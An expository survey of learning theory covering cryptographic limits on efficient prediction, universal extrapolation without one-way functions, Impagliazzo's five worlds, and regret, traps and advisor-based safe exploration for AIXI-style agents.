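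Kearns and Valiant conclude that an efficient learner for such formulas could break RSA, even if its predictions were only slightly better than guessing. They prove the same for finite automata (machines with a limited number of states) and for threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, which they describe as simplified neural networks. Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, extended several of these results to learners that can choose their inputs. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* uses the same kind of argument to show that a learner that does slightly better than chance on regular expressions, the patterns used in text searches, would break a proposed family of very simple generators.

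### Hardness that depends on the form of the answer

Some earlier hardness results have no such consequences for prediction, because they depend on how the learner must express its answer. For example, a rule might consist of three lists of conditions and give a 1 when every condition on at least one list holds. Servedio explains why such rules are hard to learn if the learner's answer must also consist of three lists. The proof starts from the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. It turns each point and line into a labelled example so that some three-list rule fits all the examples if and only if such a colouring exists.

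A learner restricted to three-list rules could therefore solve the colouring problem. That problem is NP-complete, so an efficient solution to it would yield one for every problem whose answers are easy to check. However, every three-list rule has an equivalent form that requires at least one condition to hold in each of many groups of three. A learner that can give its answer in this second form can learn the three-list rules efficiently.

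A predictor just has to supply probabilities, so only hardness results that hold whatever form the answer takes can limit it. NP-hardness has not yielded such results for efficient hypotheses. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013) observe in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* that the standard reductions do not seem to apply. In the colouring problem, for instance, a learner free to use any rule may fit the examples even when no colouring exists, so we can't infer anything about the network from its success.

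NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm for an NP-complete problem fails on some inputs, but those inputs might be rare and hard to find. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, because a seed or key picked at random must be safe. As Goldberg and colleagues explain, nobody knows whether worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness, or whether average-case hardness is enough for one-way functions.

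These hardness results need some unproved assumption, because if P equalled NP, an efficient program could find a small circuit to fit any set of examples that has one, and it would need only a modest number of samples to predict accurately. Daniely and colleagues replaced the cryptographic assumptions with the assumption that certain random systems of constraints are hard to recognise as unsatisfiable. According to Servedio, other researchers soon refuted this assumption with an efficient algorithm, but later work proved many of the same results from weaker, more standard assumptions.

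### Fortnow's model of trained networks

Pseudorandom data limits how well an efficient learner can do and determines what the best efficient forecasts look like. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) works this out for an abstract model of trained neural networks.

A language model gives probabilities for the next token, a short piece of text, so like any predictor it defines a distribution. Its distribution covers all texts that fit in its context window, the amount it can read at once. Fortnow calls a distribution computable if, given any string, a fast program can add up the probabilities of all strings that come before it alphabetically. He proves that a distribution is computable in this sense exactly when a fast program can calculate its next-bit probabilities. A distribution is sampleable if a fast program can use coin flips to produce strings with the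 right frequencies. Sampling is easier than computing the probabilities.

The generator with a random seed is sampleable, because one can toss 256 coins to choose the seed and then run the generator. But if the generator is secure, it is not computable in Fortnow's sense. Pathak's *Paper Review* gives a short proof. If a fast program could calculate the probability of any string, a fast test could accept exactly the strings with probability above zero. The test would accept everything the generator can produce but almost no random strings, because at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings are outputs. It would therefore distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings, which no fast test can do if the generator is secure.

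Fortnow treats the network's weights as "advice", which in complexity theory is extra information given to a program for each input length, limited in size but not in how hard it was to find. He estimates that leading models have about a trillion weights and a context window of about a million tokens, so the number of weights is roughly the square of the input length. Because training takes months and a reply takes seconds or minutes, he limits the finished network's running time but not the training time.

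Two other features of the model need some justification. A network about a hundred layers deep can't perform every polynomial-time calculation in a single pass, but it can write out intermediate steps or run code. Its last operation, softmax, gives every token a probability above zero. Fortnow assumes that no n-bit text has a probability below 2^(−nᵏ) for some fixed k, so the loss never exceeds nᵏ bits.

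Training aims to reduce average log loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(D‖μ) is the average number of bits by which model μ's loss exceeds that of the true distribution D. For a million bits generated from a 256-bit seed, the coin-flipper's divergence is 999,744 bits if every seed gives a different string, which seems to leave a lot of room for a better model.

Fortnow's theorem shows that if a fast model μ predicts the output of a secure generator at least as well as the coin-flipper does, μ must be almost identical to the coin-flipper. More precisely, KL(U‖μ) is negligible, where U is the uniform distribution over strings.

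For the proof, let f(x) be the model's loss on string x minus the coin-flipper's loss, which is always n bits. On pseudorandom strings, the average of f is at most zero, because the model does at least as well as the coin-flipper. On truly random strings, the average is KL(U‖μ), which is never negative. A fast program can calculate f, so the two averages must be almost equal. Otherwise, a fast test could tell the two kinds of string apart by answering yes with probability equal to the model's loss divided by nᵏ, which is at most 1 because the loss is at most nᵏ bits. Since the first average is at most zero, KL(U‖μ) can be at most negligibly above zero.

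The same comparison shows that no fast model can beat the coin-flipper by more than a negligible amount on average. If the model gives some strings probability zero, its divergence may be infinite, but Fortnow proves that the total difference between its probabilities and the uniform ones is still negligible.

Because the theorem allows any weights of polynomial size, it rules out any better fast model, even one that no training method could find. But it applies only if each string comes from a fresh seed. If all the training and test data came from a single seed, the weights could store that seed.

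Fortnow also describes a source that a fast model can predict well, though efficient training can't find that model. Suppose a cipher always uses the same key, and each piece of data is an encrypted message followed by the original. A network with the key in its weights can predict the second half by decrypting the first. Finding those weights from examples would break the cipher. An efficient learner therefore does far worse than an efficient hypothesis here, whereas on strings from fresh seeds the coin-flipper already does about as well as any fast model can.

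Real data usually mix patterns with apparent noise, and Pathak generalises the theorem to cover such data. If some fast model produces strings that no efficient test can distinguish from the data, the fast model with the lowest average loss must be very close to that model. For example, suppose each pseudorandom bit appears twice in a row. The best fast model assigns a probability of about 1/2 to a 1 at each bit's first appearance, then predicts the copy almost with certainty. It loses about half a million bits on a million symbols, because it treats as random only the first appearances, which it can't calculate.

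### Whether treating the data as chance is a failure

In his blog post *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), Fortnow compares this to a coin toss, which people treat as random because the physics is too complicated to work out. He traces the idea to Laplace, who held that probability compensates for human ignorance of causes.

By the definitions used for Solomonoff's predictor, the coin-flipper fails on pseudorandom data. It isn't optimal, because its regret against a short, fast program equals the length of the string. It isn't reliable either, since once the seed is fixed, the true probability of each next bit is 0 or 1, while the forecast stays at 1/2. A reader of Fortnow's post asked whether the theorem means that these models can't approximate most generators. Statistically, they can't, because a generator with a short seed produces only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. But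 no efficient observer without the seed could detect the error.

The case for accepting the coin-flipper's forecasts is that the winning program contains a secret, the seed, that the learner lacks. Kosoy likewise compares this advantage to knowing the password to an account. One argument for optimality was that a learner should keep up with any method its makers could have used instead. That argument doesn't apply here, because nobody without the seed could have picked the right program out of 10⁷⁷, except by extraordinary luck. A learner that stayed within a few bits of every efficient program would have to discover such secrets from their effects, which secure cryptography prevents.

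For pseudorandom data, it is more reasonable to compare an efficient learner with other efficient learners than with every efficient hypothesis. But on such data, this comparison can't distinguish a good learner from one that always answers 1/2, because both get almost the same score. It also leaves out rivals who hold the seed, and they may exist. Alice, for example, can read messages that look like noise to Eve, so Eve's forecasts may be the best available to her and still leave her at a serious disadvantage.

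Treating the unknown as chance doesn't always produce forecasts that look like the data, either. Let x be a random string and f a one-way function, and suppose the data consist of f(x) followed by x. An efficient learner can't work out x from f(x), so it has to spread its probability over many candidates. But anyone can apply f to a string sampled from its forecast and see that the result doesn't match the f(x) in the data. No fast model passes this test, because one that did could be used to invert f. If x came first, a learner that knew f could predict the second half perfectly. Pathak's theorem doesn't apply when f(x) comes first, since it requires a fast model that no efficient test can tell from the data.

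How often such data arise outside cryptography is an empirical question. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) criticises an argument that machine learning can't efficiently produce human-like behaviour. One of its objections is that nobody has shown that humans naturally behave in unlearnable ways, such as by following the output of a cryptographic hash function. Goldberg and colleagues see no conflict between the hardness theorems and the success of machine learning, because the theorems concern guarantees for all polynomial-size circuits, and practical methods are not known to offer one.

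## The assumptions under which efficient universal prediction is possible

If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can predict every fast source of data. In *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) announced that, conversely, if no one-way functions exist, an efficient learner can predict nearly everything a fast process is likely to produce. They summed up the two results as "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not".

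### Extrapolating by inverting a universal machine

Universal extrapolation means predicting an unknown sequence with a time-limited version of Solomonoff's prior. This prior, M_T(x), is the probability that a universal machine run for T steps on coin flips produces output starting with x. The forecast probability of a 1 after x is then M_T(x1)/M_T(x). If an s-bit program generates the data within the time limit, the coin flips spell out that program with probability about 2⁻ˢ. M_T therefore gives each sequence at least about 2⁻ˢ times the probability the source gives it, so the forecasts' total log loss is at most about s bits more than that of the source's own probabilities. The program doesn't have to calculate these probabilities, so a generator with a random seed counts as a source.

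The hard part is calculating M_T(x), because a million coin flips can come up in 2^1,000,000 ways. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient program can invert the machine on typical outputs, which means finding an input that makes the machine print x. But M_T(x) depends on how many inputs do this, and finding one isn't enough to determine the number.

Impagliazzo and Levin solve this with hashing. They pick a random function that maps each k-bit string to an input for the machine, then use the inverter to look for a k-bit string that maps to an input that prints x. If one input in a million prints x, such a string is likely to exist once k reaches about 20, because 2²⁰ is about a million. For at least two thirds of the random functions, the smallest k that works is within 3 of −log₂ M_T(x).

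Inverting a function might be easy at some input lengths and hard at others, so the result applies to each range of lengths separately. Impagliazzo and Levin conclude that any given level of technology is "capable of either universal extrapolation or cryptography, but not both". They left the details to a final paper. Hirahara and Nanashima gave what they call the first written proof of the main proposition 33 years later, in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023).

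### One-way functions and short programs

Liu and Pass (2020) prove in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if and only if a single natural problem, computing time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, is mildly hard on average. The time-bounded complexity Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the n-bit string x within t(n) steps, where t is a polynomial at least slightly larger than n. Mildly hard on average means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. Few strings have programs much shorter than themselves, so always answering n is nearly right for most strings, and the hard part is finding the exact value.

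To prove one direction, take the function that maps a number ℓ and an ℓ-bit program to ℓ and whatever the program prints in t(n) steps. This function is easy to compute. Anyone who could invert it could find Kᵗ(x) for most strings x by asking for a 1-bit program that prints x, then a 2-bit program, and so on. So if Kᵗ is hard to compute, the function is hard to invert. The other direction is harder to prove because an algorithm that computes Kᵗ correctly on most strings could still be wrong on every output of a pseudorandom generator, since such outputs are very rare.

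### Learning on average without one-way functions

Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) use universal extrapolation to build learning algorithms. In their setting, an efficient process picks a source at random, for instance by tossing coins for a 256-bit seed, and the source generates the data. They prove that an efficient learner can predict nearly all such sources if and only if one-way functions don't exist. If the seed has s bits, the learner needs on the order of s/(ε²δ) symbols for its forecast to be within ε of the true probabilities, except with probability δ.

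One application is impersonation. Alice and Bob share a secret and exchange messages. Eve, who has seen only the messages, has to produce Bob's next message with the right probabilities. Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum showed in 2006 that if there are no one-way functions, Eve can do this when she knows the code that Alice and Bob are running. Hirahara and Nanashima show that she can do it without knowing the code.

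The absence of one-way functions is also equivalent to several other kinds of efficient learning on average, including approximating an unknown distribution from independent samples and finding a rule nearly as good as the best one when no rule fits all the labels. Even doing slightly better than chance on randomly chosen circuits, when the learner can choose the inputs, is possible only if these harder tasks are possible too.

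### Computational depth

These results allow exceptions, and Hirahara and Nanashima use computational depth to describe them. The depth of a string x at time t is

depth(x) = −log₂ Q(x) − K(x),

where Q(x) is the probability that a universal machine prints exactly x when it runs for t steps on t coin flips, and K(x) is the ordinary Kolmogorov complexity. The first term is roughly the length of the shortest fast description of x, and the second is the length of the shortest description at any speed.

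A string of a thousand zeros has low depth because a short, fast program prints it. A thousand coin flips also have low depth, because they almost certainly have no short program. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator is shallow too, since a short, fast program prints it, although no efficient learner can find that program. A 1,000-bit string would be deep if a 50-bit program printed it after 2⁵⁰⁰ steps and no fast program for it were much shorter than 1,000 bits. Its depth would then be about 950.

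Efficient processes almost never produce deep strings. The chance of producing a string deeper than k is at most about t/2ᵏ. When t is a million and k is 60, this bound is about one in a trillion.

Depth also limits where an inverter that works on average can fail. If its failures have a total probability of 2⁻ᵏ, a program with unlimited time could list them all and give each one a code about k bits shorter than its fast description, so every failure has a depth of at least about k. To succeed on every string up to depth k, the inverter needs a failure rate of about 2⁻ᵏ, which takes time exponential in k.

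For the same reason, the 2023 learner's running time is exponential in the depth of the source's secret. This rarely matters if an efficient process generated the secret, but the results don't cover every source. For example, a fast program can have a deep 1,000-bit string built in, and predicting its output could take the learner about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

### A guarantee for every efficient source

In *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) found a way to predict even these sources under a stronger assumption. They assume that some efficient randomized algorithm, given any string x of length n and any time limit t, almost always outputs a number between K(x) and Kᵗ(x) + O(log n).

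Such an algorithm would break every pseudorandom generator. If a generator with a 5,000-bit program produced a million bits from a 256-bit seed, the algorithm's estimate for them would be at most slightly more than 5,256, whereas its estimate for a million coin flips would almost certainly be close to a million.

The assumption is equivalent to being able to compute Kᵗ on average without errors. An errorless algorithm may give up on a small share of random strings, but it doesn't give wrong answers. The algorithms in Liu and Pass's theorem may give wrong answers without warning, and it is an open problem whether the two kinds of average-case easiness are equivalent. The assumption would follow if every problem in NP (the problems whose answers are easy to check) were easy on average in the errorless sense, so it is weaker than P = NP.

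Suppose that some randomized program of s bits generates m symbols in t steps, and that m is at least on the order of s/(ε²δ). The theorem guarantees that, at a randomly chosen position in the sequence, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's forecast is within ε of the true distribution of the next symbol given all earlier ones, so no event's probability is off by more than ε. The learner's running time is polynomial in 1/ε and t^(1/δ). The learner takes the limits s and t as inputs, and the guarantee holds for every program within them.

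This makes the learner reliable and able to run in polynomial time. It doesn't prove that the learner is optimal, because the data must come from a program within the limits.

### Advice and context

The learner divides the sequence into blocks. To predict a symbol, it samples a random program that can read all the earlier blocks (the "advice") and whose output starts with the symbols already seen in the current block (the "context"). It then predicts whatever symbol that program prints next.

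The context makes this slow because a program has to reproduce it, whereas it can read the advice directly. Finding programs that reproduce the context is an inversion problem, and the time needed is exponential in the depth of the context given the advice. For example, if a source prints the same deep block repeatedly, a short, fast program can copy each block after the first from the advice, so the depth of those blocks given the advice is close to zero.

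Hirahara and Nanashima prove that something similar happens for every source. The depths of the blocks, each measured given all the earlier blocks, add up to at most about the depth of the whole sequence, plus a term of order log t for each block. The whole sequence almost always has a depth of at most about s, because an efficient program can't create depth that its code doesn't contain. If there are at least s/log t blocks, the average depth per block is therefore on the order of log t, and a typical block takes only polynomial time.

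The new assumption is needed to prove a chain rule for fast descriptions, from which the rule for depths follows. Under this chain rule, describing the blocks one at a time, with the earlier ones as advice, takes at most about log t more bits per block than describing the whole sequence at once. Directly extending earlier proofs for two blocks would give an error proportional to the square of the number of blocks, which is too large to be useful. Hirahara and Nanashima's proof keeps the error proportional to the number of blocks.

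The chain rule also shows that moving old data from the context to the advice hardly affects the forecasts, since the extra bits are spread over a long block. The learner still needs some context, because some random programs print arbitrary symbols regardless of the advice. Without a context to eliminate them, the forecast would stay a fixed distance from the truth even on a perfectly regular sequence.

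### A 1,000-bit source

Suppose the source is a 1,000-bit program, ε and δ are both 0.1, and all the hidden constants equal 1. The learner then needs 1,000 × 100 × 10 = 1,000,000 symbols. If the source takes about one step per symbol, t is also about a million, so log₂ t is about 20. The learner uses 50 blocks of 20,000 symbols each.

Its forecasts lose about 20 bits more per block than the true probabilities would, or 0.001 bits per symbol. At most a tenth of the positions can have an expected extra loss above 0.01 bits, ten times this average. By Pinsker's inequality, an expected extra loss of 0.01 bits implies an error of at most 0.06 in the probability of any event, which is within the allowed 0.1.

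The running time, however, is impractical. If the average depth per block is 20, up to a tenth of the blocks may have a depth above 200, so the learner has to allow for depths up to 200. That requires about 2²⁰⁰ steps (t¹⁰, or roughly 10⁶⁰), which would take a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second more than 10³⁴ years. The time is still polynomial in t, because the exponent depends only on the allowed failure rate.

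Unlimited computing time would not much reduce the number of symbols needed. Any learner needs at least on the order of s/ε² + s/δ symbols, which is 110,000 in this example. The s/δ term comes from Putnam's construction, since a 1,000-bit program can contain about 500 bits of a sequence that makes the learner fail. The learner fails on all 500, so it needs at least 5,000 symbols to bring its failure rate down to a tenth.

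In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (2025), a revised version of the paper, Hirahara and Nanashima replace t^(1/δ) with a fixed power of t. They start with a version of the learner that handles about three quarters of the blocks. They merge neighbouring blocks that it handles well, which at least halves the number of blocks, and repeat the process on the new blocks. After four passes, the learner has handled more than nine tenths of the original blocks. The learner compares its own loss on each block with an estimate from the proof of the chain rule, because it can't calculate which blocks are shallow without computing K, which is uncomputable.

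The faster learner requires a much longer sequence. For n-bit symbols, it needs s·n²/(ε⁶δ⁵) of them, ignoring logarithmic factors, which comes to 10¹⁴ × n² for the 1,000-bit source. A separate theorem keeps the smaller bound of about a million symbols, but its learner runs more slowly and must be given the total length of the sequence in advance.

### Independent examples, and a predictor that needs no assumption

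Independent examples are easier to learn from than sequences because the learner can run several times with a moderate failure rate and then choose from the largest group of results that agree. If NP is easy on average in the errorless sense, the learner can use this method to efficiently approximate any distribution that a fast program can sample. It can also efficiently learn any fast rule from labelled examples when a fast program can sample the inputs.

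Learning a rule takes on the order of s/ε² examples, where s now covers the descriptions of both the rule and the input distribution. An earlier method needed about s³/ε⁸. With s = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the new bound is 100,000 examples and the old one is 10¹⁷. However, the earlier method can also compete with the best rule when no rule fits the labels, and it is unknown whether the new approach can be extended to do this in general.

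Hirahara and Nanashima also construct an efficient predictor whose guarantee requires no unproved assumption. It predicts single bits to any fixed accuracy and uses blocks of a fixed length, so the context is short. If the context is at most 20 bits long, random programs print it about once in a million tries, up to a constant factor, so the predictor can find such a program by trial and error. With a suitable time limit, it succeeds on every source that any efficient predictor can predict to the same standard.

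They prove that these are exactly the sources that compress well one block at a time when a fast decoder can read the earlier blocks. If their assumption about Kᵗ holds, these sources include every efficient source with a short program. If one-way functions exist, the predictor fails on pseudorandom data, as any efficient predictor must. Like Levin's search, it does as well as is possible, but the constant factor in its running time may make it too slow to use.

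### Impagliazzo's five worlds

*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five worlds that are consistent with what complexity theorists can prove. To compare them, Impagliazzo imagines a teacher, Grouse, who wants to embarrass the young Gauss with a problem that Grouse can answer and Gauss can't.

In Algorithmica, one of Impagliazzo's five possible worlds, P = NP or something close to it is true, so any problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently. This lets a learner find the simplest program that reproduces an expert's answers. Impagliazzo suggests that a computer could learn to recognise grammatical English from examples alone, as long as people use some simple algorithm to do it.

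In Heuristica, some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average. Hard instances exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it. For example, a teacher might need a week to find a problem that a student couldn't solve in a day. If "easy on average" is meant in the errorless sense, the 2025 theorem applies, and an efficient learner can predict every efficient source.

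In Pessiland, hard problems are easy to produce, but there are no one-way functions, so nobody can produce a hard problem together with its solution. Impagliazzo calls this the worst of all possible worlds. Hirahara and Nanashima call it a "wonderland for machine learning" and propose the name Learnabilica, because an efficient learner could predict nearly all the sources that efficient processes are likely to produce. The known methods still take exponential time on deep sources. It is unclear whether an efficient universal agent could exist there, because planning involves optimization problems that may remain hard.

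One-way functions exist in the last two of Impagliazzo's five worlds, Minicrypt and Cryptomania. In both, people can create hard problems whose solutions they already know. Efficient universal learning is impossible in both because one-way functions can be used to generate pseudorandom data, which no efficient learner can predict. Cryptomania also has public-key cryptography, and in 1995 Impagliazzo thought it was the closest to the real world because nobody knew how to break RSA.

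Nobody has published a proof of which world we live in. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *AI's assault on the impossible*, report rumours of unpublished AI breakthroughs in late November 2026, but they treat P versus NP as unsolved. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) also treats the hardness of these problems as conjecture.

That same month, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, each with a version for the proof-checking software Lean. The theorem implies that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, whose formula is the determinant's without the minus signs. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that this doesn't settle P versus NP because an algebraic circuit must give the right formula for all numbers using only addition and multiplication,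 whereas an ordinary computer can manipulate 0s and 1s in any way and so has more possible shortcuts. An Oxford researcher quoted in 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026) says that P versus NP will still need new mathematical methods.

A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica. Efficient universal prediction would still be possible in Heuristica, and possible on average in Pessiland. Ruling out those two worlds as well would require proving that one-way functions exist, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP.

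## What changes when the learner has to act

With unlimited computing time, a forecaster can compete with every computable predictor, as Solomonoff's mixture does. But even unlimited computing time doesn't let an agent compete with every computable policy, because its actions change what happens next, sometimes irreversibly.

At each step, an agent chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action from the history so far. An environment is a hypothesis that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history and action. The agent's regret in an environment is the expected total reward of the best policy for that environment, minus the agent's own.

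AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, applies Solomonoff's mixture to computable environments. It plans ahead and chooses the action with the highest expected reward under the mixture, giving less weight to later rewards.

### Traps

Suppose an agent must press button A or button B. In the first environment, A brings a reward of 1 at every later step and B brings 0, whatever the agent does afterwards. In the second, the rewards are swapped. A few lines of code can describe either environment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

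An agent that presses A with probability p has an average regret per step of 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. These add up to 1, so the regret is at least 1/2 per step in one of the environments, or half a million over a million steps. Computing power makes no difference, because the agent has no relevant information before it presses. So no agent, computable or not, can compete with the best policy in every computable environment.

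The guarantee for forecasting still holds. A mixture that gives each environment a weight of 1/2 loses one bit on the first reward and nothing after that. After one step, the agent also knows which environment it is in and can predict all its future rewards perfectly, but it can no longer change them.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once entered, makes the agent's regret grow in proportion to time. Whether a state is a trap depends on how one describes the uncertainty. If a fair coin inside a single environment decides which button is good, even the best policy no longer knows the answer in advance, so every agent has zero regret, although its prospects are the same as before.

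### The password game

Ruling out traps isn't enough. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes a game in which the agent can recover from every mistake. The agent enters a password into a terminal one bit at a time, and starts again if the password is wrong. Once it enters the right password, it gets a reward of 1 at every step while it stays logged in.

If the password has 40 random bits, there are about 1.1 trillion possibilities. The agent has to try about 550 billion of them on average, which takes 22 trillion steps at 40 steps per attempt. A policy with the password built in succeeds after 40 steps. The agent's regret is therefore about 22 trillion, although the password adds only 40 bits to the environment's description.

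Computing power doesn't help here either, because each failed attempt eliminates only one password. A forecaster watching someone else log in would see the whole password and could keep its loss on it to 40 bits.

The password game rules out a regret bound that grows more slowly than time and is polynomial in both the environment's description length and its diameter, which is the time an informed agent may need to get from one state to another. Lengthening the password from 40 to 80 bits roughly doubles the diameter and adds only 40 bits to the description, but it multiplies the number of possible passwords by about a trillion.

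Kosoy suggests treating the password as chance, so that the agent competes with a policy built with knowledge of how the terminal works but not of the password. A measure called sophistication could separate the terminal's rules from the password. It is the length of the shortest program that can result from splitting a nearly shortest description into a program and its input. The rules then go in the program and the random password in the input. Kosoy hopes for a regret bound based on this distinction, and has a related conjecture that treats pseudorandom seeds as passwords.

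### What AIXI does guarantee

By definition, AIXI has the highest expected reward of any policy, averaged over all computable environments weighted by the prior. This average is the Legg–Hutter score, which *From AGI to ASI* describes as a formal definition of machine intelligence. But a high average doesn't guarantee a high reward in any particular environment. For example, if the two button environments have equal weight, pressing either button gives the same average reward, and the agent may still get no reward forever.

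The average also depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. For Solomonoff's predictor, changing the language changes the guarantee by a fixed number of bits. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the same change can completely alter AIXI's behaviour.

The construction starts with any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. It adds an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. Combining this environment with ξ, at weights of 1/2 and 0.005, gives another universal mixture, because every computable environment keeps some weight. While the agent does nothing, both parts make the same predictions, so no observation can change the odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the punishing environment. If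 the agent did anything else, its expected reward would be below 0.01 per step. AIXI therefore does nothing for as long as it expects doing nothing to earn more than 0.01 per step.

The same change adds at most eight bits to a forecaster's total log loss, because the new mixture gives every string at least 0.005 times its old probability. But it can determine every action AIXI ever takes. In a game that rewards each correctly predicted bit, Leike and Hutter can make AIXI get only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. Their method doesn't work if the agent cares only about the next reward, because later punishment then has no influence on its actions.

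The Legg–Hutter score is just as sensitive to the choice of universal machine. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some universal machine gives it nearly the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural but know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. If we require a machine to be easy to simulate on some reference machine, we still have to choose the reference machine.

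AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in some, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. Wherever a policy first differs from another, some environment rewards that policy's choice forever and punishes the other's.

### Why exploring everything is dangerous

A weaker standard, strong asymptotic optimality, does not count past mistakes against the agent. It requires that in every computable environment, with probability 1, the agent's expected reward approaches the best still available from its current position. An agent in a trap can easily meet this standard, because every policy does equally badly there.

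According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, researchers once conjectured that AIXI meets this standard, but it doesn't in general. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2011 theorem that no deterministic policy can even guarantee that its value will eventually come within a fixed distance of the best value, if that distance is less than 1/4.

AIXI may stop exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or, with prior probability 1/2, gives 0 forever. Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as one received a step earlier. At the start, the second action is worth trying. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it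 will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, compared with a certain 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the second action starts giving 1 at step 200, the agent will miss half the available reward from then on.

More exploration can fix this. Kim and Lee's agent acts at random on a small fraction of steps and can come as close to the best value as its designers choose. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true probabilities of its own future rewards.

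However, Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that explores enough to meet the standard in every computable environment will, with probability 1, either cause its own destruction or lose the ability to do so. They count losing that ability as incapacitation for an advanced agent in the real world. They assume that in the true environment, nothing the agent does can lead to nearly maximal rewards forever.

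Suppose the agent gave up on some course of action after n attempts. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. The agent must do well in that environment too, so it can never give up. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about one in 23,000.

Cohen and colleagues therefore think it may be reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. Asymptotic optimality is a poor standard for dangerous environments, since it doesn't penalise an agent for falling into a trap and requires the kind of exploration that leads to traps.

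### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls it a "big open question" what agents should do when there may be traps. Existing proposals either restrict the environment or give the agent help.

The most common assumption is that the environment has no traps, meaning that the agent can recover from every mistake. Efficient algorithms can then approach the best policy in environments with a small number of states. But as *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out, the assumption is false in the real world, where jumping off a cliff is often irreversible. Without it, even approximating the plan with the highest expected reward is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. Relying on the assumption can also be dangerous because, as Kosoy notes, algorithms with low regret in sufficiently general trap-free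 environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Another option is to give the agent some actions that are known to be safe. By exploring with these, it may discover more safe actions, which it can use to discover others. It competes only with the best policy that sticks to actions the agent can discover this way. But someone has to supply the first safe actions, and if the agent considers a rich class of environments, it can never be quite sure that a new action is safe.

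In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can instead hand any decision to an advisor and watch what it does. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least some fixed chance of choosing the best action in every state. The agent takes an action on its own only if every hypothesis it still considers implies that the advisor might take that action. In the two-button example, each button is bad under one hypothesis, so the agent lets the advisor choose which to press.

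An agent that plans about h steps ahead has regret on the order of h^(3/4) and delegates on the order of h^(1/4) decisions. If h is 100 million and the hidden constants are 1, its regret is a million and it delegates 100 decisions. But the proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the regret bound grows roughly as N^(3/2) for N hypotheses. For 2⁴⁰ hypotheses, this factor alone is about 10¹⁸, so the result is far from a universal guarantee.

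Other results with advisors cover more environments but give weaker guarantees. Cohen and colleagues describe an idealised agent, Mentee, that considers every computable environment and leaves all exploration to a mentor. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers, but it may still do much worse than the best policy.

Plaut and colleagues also compare the agent with its mentor. They allow infinitely many states, assuming that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar states. The average regret and the rate of asking for help both approach zero, but slowly if states have many dimensions. With ten dimensions, and with the bound's hidden constants set to 1, the bound on average regret is still about 0.4 after a billion steps.

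Asking for help doesn't work for every possible mentor. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an agent either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can avoid both if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner can learn. The limits on universal prediction therefore also apply here, since no computable learner can predict every computable mentor.

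### Whether the world fits these assumptions

An advisor must have learned about the dangers somehow, and humanity as a whole had no advisor. Kosoy suggested in a 2018 online discussion that people have avoided traps mainly because the world is fairly favourable. One person or a small group can rarely ruin everything, so each human life is like an episode after which the rest of humanity can carry on.

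Another researcher replied that people also avoid traps by thinking, citing nuclear deterrence and the restrictions on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Kosoy answered that CFCs never gave a small group the power to destroy humanity, and that governments acted only after some damage was apparent.

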